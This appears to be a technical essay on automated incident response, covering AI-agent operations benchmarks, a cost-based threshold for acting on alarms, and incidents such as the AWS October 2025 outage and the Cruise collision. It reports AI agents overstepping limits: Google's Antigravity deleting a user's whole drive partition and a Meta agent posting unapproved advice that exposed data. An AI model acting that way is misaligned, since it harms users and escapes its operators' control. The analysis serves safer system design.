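
To test agents on live systems, researchers run a copy of a web shop or booking site with simulated customers, break something in it, and give the agent tools to inspect and change the system. Strong agents now find two earlier benchmarks of this type, AIOpsLab and ITBench, fairly easy. With the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, Stratus repaired 83% of the 34 problems that Clark and colleagues took over from them. (Part of ITBench was easy to begin with. In 8 of its 18 repair tasks, software that just keeps restarting components clears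 the alarm and passes, with the fault still there.)

The newer benchmark from Clark and colleagues has 90 problems, including failing hardware and overloads that persist after their trigger is gone. They ran every agent with and without noise, meaning brief disturbances that need no repair, such as a component that crashes and restarts by itself. An agent that tries to fix one of these disturbances is responding to a false alarm.

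| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without → with noise | Successful repair, without → with noise | Both, without → with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% → 63% | 76% → 76% | 61% → 54% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% → 52% | 79% → 61% | 55% → 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70% → 59% | 64% → 62% | 53% → 46% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40% → 38% | 40% → 42% | 27% → 27% |

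Noise made every agent's diagnoses worse, but only Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired clearly fewer faults. Depending on the agent, 22% to 62% of wrong diagnoses were still followed by a successful repair. Sometimes a standard fix for the symptom works, and sometimes the agent detects that the fault is still there and tries something else. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Extra attempts do no harm on a test system, but on a real one each attempt changes a service that people are using, possibly because of a wrong diagnosis. The benchmark checks whether the system is healthy at the end and doesn't record damage along the way.

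*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) measured the effect on users. In its test, about sixty faults arrive within an hour, so around six are active at any time. Then no new faults arrive for half an hour. Every two minutes, the agent gets the list of alarms and can act. It earns credit for linking alarms to a fault, finding the cause, and repairing the fault before it ends. Faults usually end within four to twelve minutes.

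The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and a set of rules with no language model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, partly because the deadlines were short. In one case, Claude Code identified the right service, then tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the correct fix two minutes before the fault ended, too late for the fix to take effect. One agent fully dealt with none of the faults in the main test, but with 17% in easier runs that had only five faults.

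Tian and colleagues measured harm by adding up the failed and slow requests in each run and expressing the total as a percentage of the total from a run in which nobody acted. A result above 100% means the agent amplified the harm, and users would have been better off without the agent. The table shows five of the methods.

| Method | Harm to users with Kimi K2.5 | Harm to users with GPT-5.6 Luna | Actions outside the affected services (Kimi / Luna) |
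|---|---|---|---|
| RAG: retrieves data, then makes one plan per turn | 151% | 94% | 1.5% / 0% |
| Codex: a coding agent | 132% | 86% | 17% / 10% |
| Keep-agent: rules group the alarms, then one model call per turn | 92% | 85% | 1.4% / 0% |
| ReAct: alternates between reasoning and using tools | 87% | 101% | 22% / 35% |
| ORBIT: keeps a record of incidents, took no action | 93% | 99% | none |

Across all methods, harm ranged from 77% to 151% of the level with no agent. Each figure averages only three runs, and ORBIT scored 93% and 99% without taking any action, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. The 151%, from RAG with Kimi K2.5, is harder to dismiss. Nearly all of its actions targeted services that the fault could have affected, yet users had about 50% more bad requests than with no agent, so choosing relevant services evidently isn't enough to prevent harm. The same method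 probably did no harm with GPT-5.6 Luna, so the choice of model matters a lot, and stronger models have appeared since.

Neither benchmark reports what share of individual repairs did damage. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) comes closest. It simulated 100 incidents for each of three set-ups and counted an action as harmful if it would make a service miss its performance targets by more than 10% for over 30 seconds. The harm rate was 77% for agents with unrestricted command-line access, and 4% once software limited them to a short list of actions and checked each one. The simulation deliberately assumes that mistakes spread as far as possible, and the paper found lower rates on running software, so 77% is closer to a worst-case estimate than to a forecast.

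Choosing when to act can also reduce the damage. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) describes a system that first decides whether to intervene. On a test application, it cut false remediation by 39% compared with a fixed threshold and referred fewer cases to humans unnecessarily.

### Two real incidents

Both incidents began with an ordinary request and no alarm, so they are evidence about wrong targets and wrong advice, not false alarms.

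The first involved Antigravity, an AI agent from Google. It was clearing the cache of a single project when it ran a command that deleted the user's entire drive partition, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Deleting files was the right kind of action, but the agent chose the target itself. A script that could only empty one named folder could not have deleted the whole partition.

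At Meta, an employee carried out the harmful step by following flawed advice from an AI agent. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, citing The Information, reports that an engineer had asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used the agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. After the employee followed it, engineers without authorisation could see large amounts of company and user data for over two hours. Meta confirmed that an incident had occurred and rated it "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

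OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary. The summary describes a "rogue" agent that gave inaccurate advice and "acted without approval", but it leaves out the employee who made the change. In ITPro's account, the agent posted a reply without approval.

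## When acting on an alarm does more harm than the hazard

An 80% chance that an alarm is true is more than enough to justify blocking an unknown outside address for an hour, but it may not be enough to justify disconnecting a server that thousands of customers use. The probability needed to justify an action depends on how much harm the action would prevent if the alarm is true and how much it would cause if the alarm is false.

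### The action threshold

Let p now stand for the chance that an alarm is true, b for the loss that the system avoids by acting on a true alarm, and c for the cost of acting on a false one. Compared with doing nothing, acting saves b with probability p and costs c with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average if

p × b > (1 − p) × c

Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p > c / (b + c)

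Only the ratio of b to c matters, so they can be measured in any shared unit, such as dollars, hours of outage or injuries. The threshold is 50% if a mistaken action does as much harm as a correct one prevents, and 90% if it does nine times as much.

Suppose that isolating a customer-facing server during a real attack avoids $500,000 of damage, and isolating it on a false alarm costs $50,000 in lost sales and staff time. The threshold is 50,000/550,000, or about 9%, so the system should isolate the server even if 90% of such alarms are false, but not if 99% are, as with the detector in the earlier worked example.

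In this rule, p is the precision of alarms like the one that just went off, not the detector's score.

### Adding the cascade

Now suppose that the company's payment and ordering systems depend on the server, and that a false isolation has a 2% chance of starting a cascade that costs $20 million. That risk adds an average of $400,000 to the cost of each false isolation, which raises c to $450,000 and the threshold to 450,000/950,000, or 47%.

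| Chance that a false isolation starts the cascade | Average cost of a false isolation (c) | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | 9% |
| 0.5% | $150,000 | 23% |
| 2% | $450,000 | 47% |
| 5% | $1,050,000 | 68% |
| 10% | $2,050,000 | 80% |

A system that leaves the cost of a cascade out of c will therefore act on too many alarms. If 20% of alarms of a given type are true, isolating the server seems to save an average of $60,000 per alarm, but it loses an average of $260,000 once the 2% risk of a cascade is included.

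This mistake is easy to make because 98% of false isolations end without a cascade. A company that reviews 30 of them has about a 55% chance of finding no cascades, and it would probably conclude that a false isolation costs $50,000.

The 47% threshold is based on the assumption that isolating the server adds the risk of a cascade only when the alarm is false. That is reasonable if ransomware would have taken the server down, because the payment system would lose it either way. But if the attacker is quietly copying data and the server would have kept running, isolating it adds the same $400,000 of risk when the alarm is true, so b falls to $100,000 and the threshold rises to 82%. Even Microsoft's investigating agent, whose alerts customers judged to be true 80% of the time, would be just below that threshold.

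### How a response does harm

To estimate c, an operator has to work out what damage an action could do. The action can remove something people need (such as a database), move a physical system into danger, or destroy the information or access needed to repair the fault.

When security software makes a mistake, it usually does harm by removing something it should have left alone. Railway, which hosts other companies' applications and databases, did this to its own customers on 11 February 2026. That morning, its engineers found that some fraud was getting past the automated checks but was not affecting customers. In the afternoon they switched on new rules that recognised abusive programs by their "fingerprint" and forced them to stop. According to Railway's own account, *Incident Report* (Over, 2026), the rules also matched legitimate programs, including customers' databases.

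The rules went live at 14:33 UTC. Engineers noticed the shutdowns at 14:47 and withdrew the rules at 14:56, but the last customers did not get their programs back until 18:31. About 3% of the programs on the platform had stopped. Railway's dashboard still listed some of them as running, and customers who tried to restart theirs by hand had to wait behind a surge of other restarts.

One of those customers was Atuin, a service that syncs programmers' command histories between their computers. It was down for about two hours, its longest outage in roughly five years (Atuin, 2026). Atuin caused some of the delay itself, because its pager was misconfigured and failed to wake anyone. Once someone was awake, moving the service to another host took about 15 minutes.

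In the formula, b was small because the fraud was not hurting customers, while c included the loss of working databases. The engineers had reason to think p was high. They had tested the rules on a separate system and then in a dry run on the real one, where the software identified targets without stopping them, and the results looked accurate. Over does not explain why the dry run missed the problem. Railway has since promised to test against a wider range of common programs and to stop its enforcement system from targeting program types it knows to be legitimate.

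Similar errors can affect software on customers' own computers. In October 2025, a faulty detection file caused a Trend Micro security product to block legitimate programs in Windows Update, which delivers security fixes (Trend Micro, 2025). On 30 April 2026, Microsoft released an update to its Defender antivirus software that flagged genuine DigiCert root certificates as Trojan malware. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. Some administrators reported that Defender had removed the certificates from their machines (Underhill, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, 2026). Microsoft confirmed that its detection logic was at fault, and a corrected update was supposed to restore the certificates automatically (Hanspal, *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, 2026).

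### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit further forward, which changes how the aircraft handles. The Independent reports that Boeing added software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the aircraft feel and fly like the older models. MCAS used a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so MCAS tilted the nose down when the measured angle was dangerously large. The software contained no trained model. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a wrong reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

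Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a badly calibrated replacement sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to the false reading. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In its *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, the European regulator EASA calls MCAS the main contributing cause of both accidents.

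MCAS was not the only cause of the first 737 MAX crash. Indonesia's official investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), has 89 findings and does not single one out (Bellamy, 2019). They include failings in maintenance, pilot training and the oversight of certification. But the investigators wrote that the design of MCAS "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control" (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019).

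The FAA's review (2020) lists three safety issues with MCAS itself: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands after each reset, and how far it could move the part of the tail that raises or lowers the nose. Boeing says the redesigned MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a wrong reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. A new cockpit alert also warns pilots when the sensors disagree.

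The formula helps explain why the original design was so dangerous. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* describes MCAS as useful but not necessary for flying the aircraft, so b was modest, but c could be the loss of everyone on board. If c is 1,000 times b, the threshold is 99.9%. One sensor can't provide that certainty, especially since near-stalls are rare in airline service and a high reading may well come from a fault.

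Boeing's redesign of MCAS, the 737 MAX system that automatically pushes the nose down, requires two sensors to agree before it acts. This makes an alarm more likely to be real, but it would not help if both sensors were wrong in the same way. It also limits MCAS to one push that the pilots can overcome, which reduces the harm from a false alarm and still protects the aircraft if both sensors fail together. The redesign depends on the pilots being able to fly without MCAS, because it switches off when the sensors disagree.

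### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit and ran over her, stopping with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, according to the reconstruction in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which draws on two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

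This was not a false alarm in the strict sense, because there really had been a collision. The error was in the description. The car's collision detection software registered an impact from the side. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the company's filing with the US road safety regulator, explains the rule that followed. After a collision, the car would either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. For this supposed side impact, the software chose to pull over. (The car used machine learning to predict where pedestrians would go, but the filing doesn't say how the software classified collisions.)

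Pulling over is often sensible, since a stationary car blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit it. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may also have been reacting to heavy criticism of robotaxis that had blocked streets. But when a car has just hit something it can't identify, leaving the lane a few seconds earlier has little benefit, while moving with a person underneath can cause terrible injuries. The car should have required close to 100% certainty before pulling over, and it was nowhere near that certain of what it had hit. A camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify them as legs.

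Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. If it had waited for them, they might have prevented the dragging. Exponent, the engineering firm that carried out one of the two investigations, acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and not driven on without checking.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed how the software classified collisions and chose a response. The company said a car with the update would have stayed still in the same situation. Cruise later stopped operating, and NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

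### Losing the means of repair

An action can make a small error last much longer if it removes the tools needed to fix that error. Railway lost such tools on 19 May 2026, when Google Cloud suspended its account in an automated action against many accounts. In another *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) of Railway call the suspension incorrect and say that Google did not contact customers individually beforehand. According to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026), Google had detected a surge of abuse, mostly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. The type of detector is unknown because Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ published *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

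Google restored access to Railway's account within 20 minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Railway's computers on Google Cloud were still off and their disks inaccessible, and the disks, network and computers each had to be recovered separately.

The failure also spread beyond Google. Railway had programs running on Amazon's cloud and on its own hardware, but the service its network used to find them ran on Google's machines. When the network's stored copies of their locations expired, these programs became unreachable too, although they were still running. Customers couldn't download their database backups either, because that required Railway's dashboard or programming interface, and both were down. So anyone whose only backups were at Railway had no quick way to start again elsewhere.

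In both Railway incidents, reversing the command took less than half an hour, but recovery took hours. An operator who bases c on the time needed to reverse a command will therefore set it much too low.

Kang and colleagues describe an even worse possibility. After maintenance, a clock in a login system drifts, and the one-time codes that staff enter stop matching. An agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes the whole organisation's credentials. That would presumably lock out the administrators who could correct the clock. Kang and colleagues would not let an agent do this on its own, and suggest smaller steps such as limiting the rate of logins or asking for a second proof of identity.

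People can also destroy evidence or data in response to a false alarm. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026) reports that after Defender flagged the certificates, some users thought their computers were infected and reinstalled the operating system. In an older case, Webroot's antivirus software wrongly flagged Windows system files as malware and quarantined them. The company warned customers not to delete the quarantine or uninstall the program, because doing either would make the files unrecoverable, according to iTnews' *Webroot bricks Windows PCs after flagging system files as malware*.

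### When weak evidence is enough

By the same formula, it is often worth acting on an alarm that is probably false. Suppose an automatic shutdown at a chemical plant costs $1 million if there was no danger, and avoids a loss of $100 million if there was. The threshold for shutting down is then a probability of just under 1% that the alarm is true. If only one alarm in 50 is true, shutting down still saves about $1 million per alarm on average, so it is worth accepting 49 unnecessary shutdowns to prevent one disaster. This assumes that the plant is safe once it has stopped, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state.

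Weaker evidence can also be enough to justify a smaller action. The system might block only the account that is renaming the files instead of isolating the server. If that saves $200,000 in a real attack and costs $5,000 after a false alarm, the threshold is 2.4%. The smaller action saves less when the alarm is true, but the system can take it much earlier.

Hazards can cascade too. If ransomware on the server has a 5% chance of spreading through the company and causing $20 million of damage, and isolation would prevent this, b rises by $1 million to $1.5 million. With c at $450,000, the threshold falls from 47% to 23%. An analysis that includes only the response's cascades will therefore set the threshold too high. The more common mistake in practice is probably to include only the hazard's, since companies usually buy these systems to prevent damage from spreading attacks.

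Doing nothing is rarely the real alternative, because a person would normally look at the alarm sooner or later. Suppose this person always reaches the right answer, but a share w of the avoidable loss occurs in the meantime. Acting at once then saves only w × b more than waiting does, and the threshold for acting without a person becomes

p > c / (w × b + c)

| Share of the avoidable loss that occurs during the wait (w) | Threshold without a cascade (c = $50,000) | Threshold with the 2% cascade risk (c = $450,000) |
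|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 17% | 64% |
| 100% | 9% | 47% |

If the harm builds up slowly, the system needs strong evidence to act before an analyst reviews the alert. If an attack can do all its damage before then, waiting is no better than doing nothing, so the original threshold applies. Real analysts also make mistakes, which lowers the value of waiting.

Operators who have just suffered a false alarm may also underestimate p the next time. text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026) advises users to be extremely careful before dismissing a detection, because attackers work hard to make malicious files look legitimate. Saraceno and Walton describe attacks that, at their peak, made some Railway customers' services completely unreachable. Installing a defensive filter caused errors at about 2,700 addresses, and later adjustments briefly blocked some legitimate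 visitors from Asia, but leaving the services open to attack would also have done harm.

The Cruise collision also includes two cases where the car was right to act on weak evidence. Shortly before the impact, its software was no longer reliably identifying the pedestrian as a person, but the car braked because something was in the road ahead. After it had started to drag her, the car detected a slipping wheel and slowed to a stop, although nothing indicated that a person was the cause. If it hadn't stopped, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

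The pedestrian entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and Koopman reports that the taxi would not have hit her if it had braked at that moment. It sent the braking command about half a second later. But braking at every hint of an obstacle can also cause crashes. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles because their software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024).

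## How a response can produce the next alarm

When a health check wrongly removes a working server, the servers that take over its traffic get busier and respond more slowly, and health checks are designed to detect slow responses. Enough false alarms can overload the remaining servers, so that the next alarm reflects a real problem.

### The arithmetic of lost capacity

Suppose ten servers can each carry 100 units of work and share a load of 700. An idle server answers in 10 milliseconds (ms) on average, and a health check fails if the answer takes more than 200 ms.

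| Servers wrongly removed | Load on each remaining server | Average response time | Health checks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 33 ms | 1 in 400 |
| 1 | 78% | 45 ms | 1 in 85 |
| 2 | 88% | 80 ms | 1 in 12 |
| 3 | 100% | keeps rising | more and more |
| 4 | 117% | rises faster | soon nearly all |

The last two columns come from a standard queueing model with random arrivals, in which the average response time is an idle server's response time divided by the share of capacity that is free. Real servers won't match these numbers exactly, but most slow down sharply as they approach full load.

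Three false removals leave seven servers at exactly full load. A fourth leaves six servers with 700 units of work and capacity for only 600, and they begin to actually fail.

For the general rule, let u be the utilisation, meaning the share of total capacity in use beforehand, and s the share of capacity removed. Each remaining server then runs at u/(1 − s) of its capacity. Overload begins when this exceeds 1, which happens if

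s > 1 − u

At 70% utilisation, the system can lose up to 30% of its servers, but at 90% it can lose only 10%. Idle servers cost money, so operators have a reason to run close to the limit, and utilisation rises further on busy afternoons, when false alarms are most frequent.

In the example, health checks fail far more often after two removals, although no server is overloaded yet. A server at 88% load is slow but works, so removing it is another mistake. After the fourth removal, the remaining servers really are failing. If they all go down, the log will contain ten alarms, six of them correct, and an engineer who reads it later may conclude that the detector was right most of the time.

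Real overload is usually worse than the table suggests, because an overloaded server also gets less useful work done. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook for engineers, gives the example of a cluster that handles 1,000 requests a second. When a neighbouring cluster fails and traffic rises to 1,200, the first cluster successfully answers well under 1,000. The chapter adds that a load balancer that avoids servers with recent errors can start the same kind of cascade, and that the whole process may take only a couple of minutes.

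The formula assumes identical servers. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second, behind a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90% of the traffic. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second. If a false alarm led to the cache being removed at that level of traffic, the database would receive ten times the requests it can handle, even though its own capacity had not changed.

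Moving work can also cause another false alarm instead of a true one. *CSNAKE* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2025), which presents a tool for finding such loops before release, describes one at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, on 30 July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a cluster manager restarted some servers and moved their data to others. A bug put a huge number of small pieces of data on a few machines. Each machine reported the status of every piece it held, so the reports became very long and arrived late. Because of the delay, the manager marked the machines as unhealthy, removed them and moved their data to other machines, whose reports then became too long as well.

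### Flapping

Some systems put a component back as soon as it looks healthy, or replace it with a new one. If the replacement fails the same test, the system can keep switching components in and out, which engineers call flapping.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case from an unnamed gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. The platform's cluster manager tried to keep a minimum number of servers active. Active servers sent it regular signals called heartbeats. If a server's heartbeat didn't arrive in time, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one.

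One day some servers crashed. The rest became so busy that they stopped sending heartbeats on time, although they were still running. The manager quickly put these busy servers to sleep but took longer to wake replacements. When the replacements started, there were too few other servers to share the load, so the replacements missed their heartbeats too. The number of active servers kept going up and down even after the crashed ones had recovered.

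Because servers take longer to wake than to put to sleep, the manager can remove them faster than it replaces them. Suppose waking a server takes three minutes, putting one to sleep is immediate, and the manager waits 30 seconds for a heartbeat. The manager can then go through about six rounds of removals before the first replacement starts work.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that wakes the replacement first and delays the sleep command. The delay must be longer than the waking time plus one heartbeat timeout, which is 3.5 minutes in this example. They proved that this manager recovers from any temporary wave of crashes, assuming, for simplicity, that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. The design works even if its engineers don't know why heartbeats go missing.

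The trouble came from combining two parts of the original system that had no obvious defect on their own. Servers that are busy with customers' requests may well send heartbeats late, and a manager should replace servers that go silent. In another case that Farahbakhsh and colleagues mention, an air conditioner failed and a server overheated, so its temperature control put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more work, which kept it hot.

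### The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in northern Virginia that included false health check failures, flapping and lost capacity. Late on 19 October, Pacific time, a software defect emptied the address record of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. Engineers restored the record by 2:25 am, but the failure had left a backlog in the systems that start new virtual computers, or instances. By 5:28 am instances were starting again, but many had to wait for the network settings they needed to communicate.

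AWS's Network Load Balancer has a separate system that checks its nodes, the machines that pass on traffic, and removes any that seem unhealthy. That morning, the system brought new instances into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Some checks then failed even though the nodes and the servers behind them were healthy, and the next check might succeed. The system removed a node or server from DNS, the directory that tells clients where to connect, after each failed check and restored it after each successful one.

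The alternating results overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks, and the delays triggered a second automatic response called failover. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, and failover directs traffic away from a zone that appears to be failing. Failover took working capacity out of service for load balancers that used several zones.

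Customers saw connection errors if the remaining capacity couldn't carry their load. An application spread evenly over three zones loses a third of its capacity when it loses one zone, so the other two can't carry the load if it was using more than two thirds of the total.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy nodes back into service and ended the errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 pm, after instance launches had recovered. Until then, the load balancers could not have failed over automatically if a zone had really failed.

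The errors ended at 9:36, but the delay in network settings that originally caused them lasted until 10:36. This is unusually good evidence that the automatic response was causing the errors.

By then the false alarms had also disrupted Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' code on demand. From 7:04 am, instances running Lambda's internal systems were terminated because of failed health checks. Unlike a node that has only been removed from the directory, which can return after its next successful check, a terminated instance has to be replaced, and AWS was still having trouble starting new ones. AWS held back Lambda's less urgent work to keep capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. Lambda had enough capacity again by 11:27 am and finished its backlog by 2:15 pm.

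The failures also reached Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres. Some callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence.

A health check, not an AI detector, started this phase. AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during failover.

Another automatic response got stuck during the outage, this time in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse. When login credentials on its machines expired without renewal, software tried to replace the machines but couldn't get new instances. The half-finished replacements left some customers unable to query their data, and AWS didn't restore access for all of them until 4:05 am the next day.

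### Overload that outlasts its trigger

AWS could end the load balancer errors by switching off one response. Other overloads continue after their original cause is gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term "metastable failure" for these in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

A metastable failure needs a trigger and a sustaining effect. The trigger is a temporary event that overloads the system, such as a surge in traffic or a loss of capacity. The sustaining effect is extra work or a further loss of capacity caused by the overload. The system is vulnerable if it can handle its normal load but couldn't recover from a large enough trigger. Huang and colleagues write that operators choose to run vulnerable systems all the time because doing so is more efficient.

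*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally gets 5. Clients give up on a request after five seconds and send it again, up to five times. Traffic rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then falls back to 5. In the simulation, the server never recovers if its queue can hold 150 requests, but it does if the queue can hold only 35.

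A server that handles 10 requests a second takes 15 seconds to clear a full queue of 150, so by the time it reaches a request, the client has given up and sent another. If each request is sent once and repeated five times, 5 new requests a second can become 30. The server then spends all its time on requests that nobody is waiting for, and the queue stays full. A full queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds to clear, so the answers arrive before the clients give up.

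A false alarm can be the trigger too. Suppose the health check has wrongly removed four of the ten servers and the other six have crashed under the load. An operator puts the four healthy servers back, but they can carry only 400 units and 700 are waiting, so they fail as well. Correcting the false alarm is no longer enough, and the operator must also shed load, or turn work away, until demand is below 400 units. Demand can then rise as the other servers return.

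If only one server is working, demand has to fall below 100, a seventh of normal. In a similar example from Google, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000, and cutting traffic to 9,000 almost certainly won't stop the crashes. If only 10% of its servers are healthy at any moment, traffic has to drop to about 1,000.

The AWS outage included a failure of this type before the load balancer trouble began. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and maintains it through a check every few minutes that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the checks failed and the leases gradually expired. Running instances were unaffected, but AWS starts new ones only on servers with a current lease, so customers who requested them received errors such as "insufficient capacity".

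DynamoDB was back at 2:25 am, which ended the trigger, but the lease manager then had to renew a very large number of leases. The work took so long that attempts timed out before finishing, and the manager queued more. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am, about three hours after the trigger ended. Restoring the leases then released the backlog of network settings that led to the false health check failures.

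Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that were metastable or plausibly so, and they added one from inside Twitter. Many of the reports were vague, so the researchers had to judge which ones to count. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures the researchers examined. Servers dropping out one after another seems to have been less common, though the list includes a 2015 AWS outage with "cascading server demotion". Operators shed load directly in over 55% of cases, and others restarted machines to clear the queues.

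Brooker (2021) thinks the original paper overstates how new the concept is, since control engineering, health care and operations research have long dealt with such problems. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the usual definition is too narrow because it requires overload with slow responses and little useful work. The flapping at the gaming platform, for example, lasted after its trigger had gone, but it showed up as a changing number of active servers. They also think that shedding load often treats only the symptom. In their simulation of repeated requests, a server that answers first attempts before repeats can recover without rejecting any requests.

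### A trained detector that causes its own alarms

The incidents so far involved health checks and timeouts. A trained detector can also cause its next alarm, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model to monitor AI agents and predict whether an agent was about to fail. On unseen tasks, it achieved an AUC of 0.94. When it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, software either undid the agent's last step and let it try again, or kept the step and added a warning, up to three times per task.

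These interventions cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39% on questions that require several pieces of evidence. They lowered Qwen-3-8B's rate by 2 to 7 percentage points and GLM-4.7's by up to 4.

Nearly all the harm came from interventions in an agent's first two steps, in tasks it would have completed if left alone. Often, after a single step was undone, the agent abandoned a correct answer and searched for something else, which triggered more interventions until they reached the limit. The first alarm was false, but the response to it put the agent in a state where the later alarms may well have been true.

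Better prediction would have helped only modestly. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of tasks with no interventions, 51% when the detector triggered them, and 49% when they occurred at random moments at the same rate. Even perfect knowledge of which tasks would fail would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points.

Vasudev and colleagues derive a rule for when to intervene. Let R be the share of failing tasks that interventions rescue, and D the share of successful tasks that they spoil. Interventions help on average only if the agent's failure rate without them is above

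D / (R + D)

Interventions help overall only when the agent's failure rate is above a threshold. This threshold has the same form as the action threshold c/(b + c), with b as the share of failing tasks that interventions rescue and c as the share of successful tasks they spoil. In a trial on simulated household chores, interventions rescued about 12% of failing tasks and spoiled about 56% of successful ones, so the threshold was 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, and the interventions helped a little. In the full test, the largest statistically clear gain was 2.8 points.

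These experiments measured success on benchmark tasks, and one agent's failure couldn't overload another. They show that an accurate detector can set off its own later alarms, but not that the effect would spread through a data centre.

### Detectors that learn from the effects of their own actions

Unlike a fixed threshold, which stays the same until somebody changes it, a model is retrained every week or month on recent data, and the automated responses it triggers have altered those data. Its mistakes can therefore affect alarms long after the original incident is over.

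*Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem at Microsoft Azure, where models predict which machines are about to fail. When a model raises an alarm, Azure may move customers' programs to another machine or restart the system underneath them. After that, nobody can tell whether the original machine would have failed without the intervention. If engineers record every such alarm as a real failure, they train the next model on the old one's false alarms as though they were correct.

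Researchers divided 35 days of Azure data into five periods, trained models on the first, and retrained them before each later period. The average F1 score fell from 78% in the second period to 57% in the fifth. On two public disk datasets, it fell by 8 and 14 points.

Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because hardware and workloads change. Li and colleagues also retrained models on the true outcomes, which they obtained for Azure through an A/B test. These models scored 72% in the last period, so the bad labels probably account for most of the drop. We can't tell from an F1 score whether the models raised more false alarms or missed more failures.

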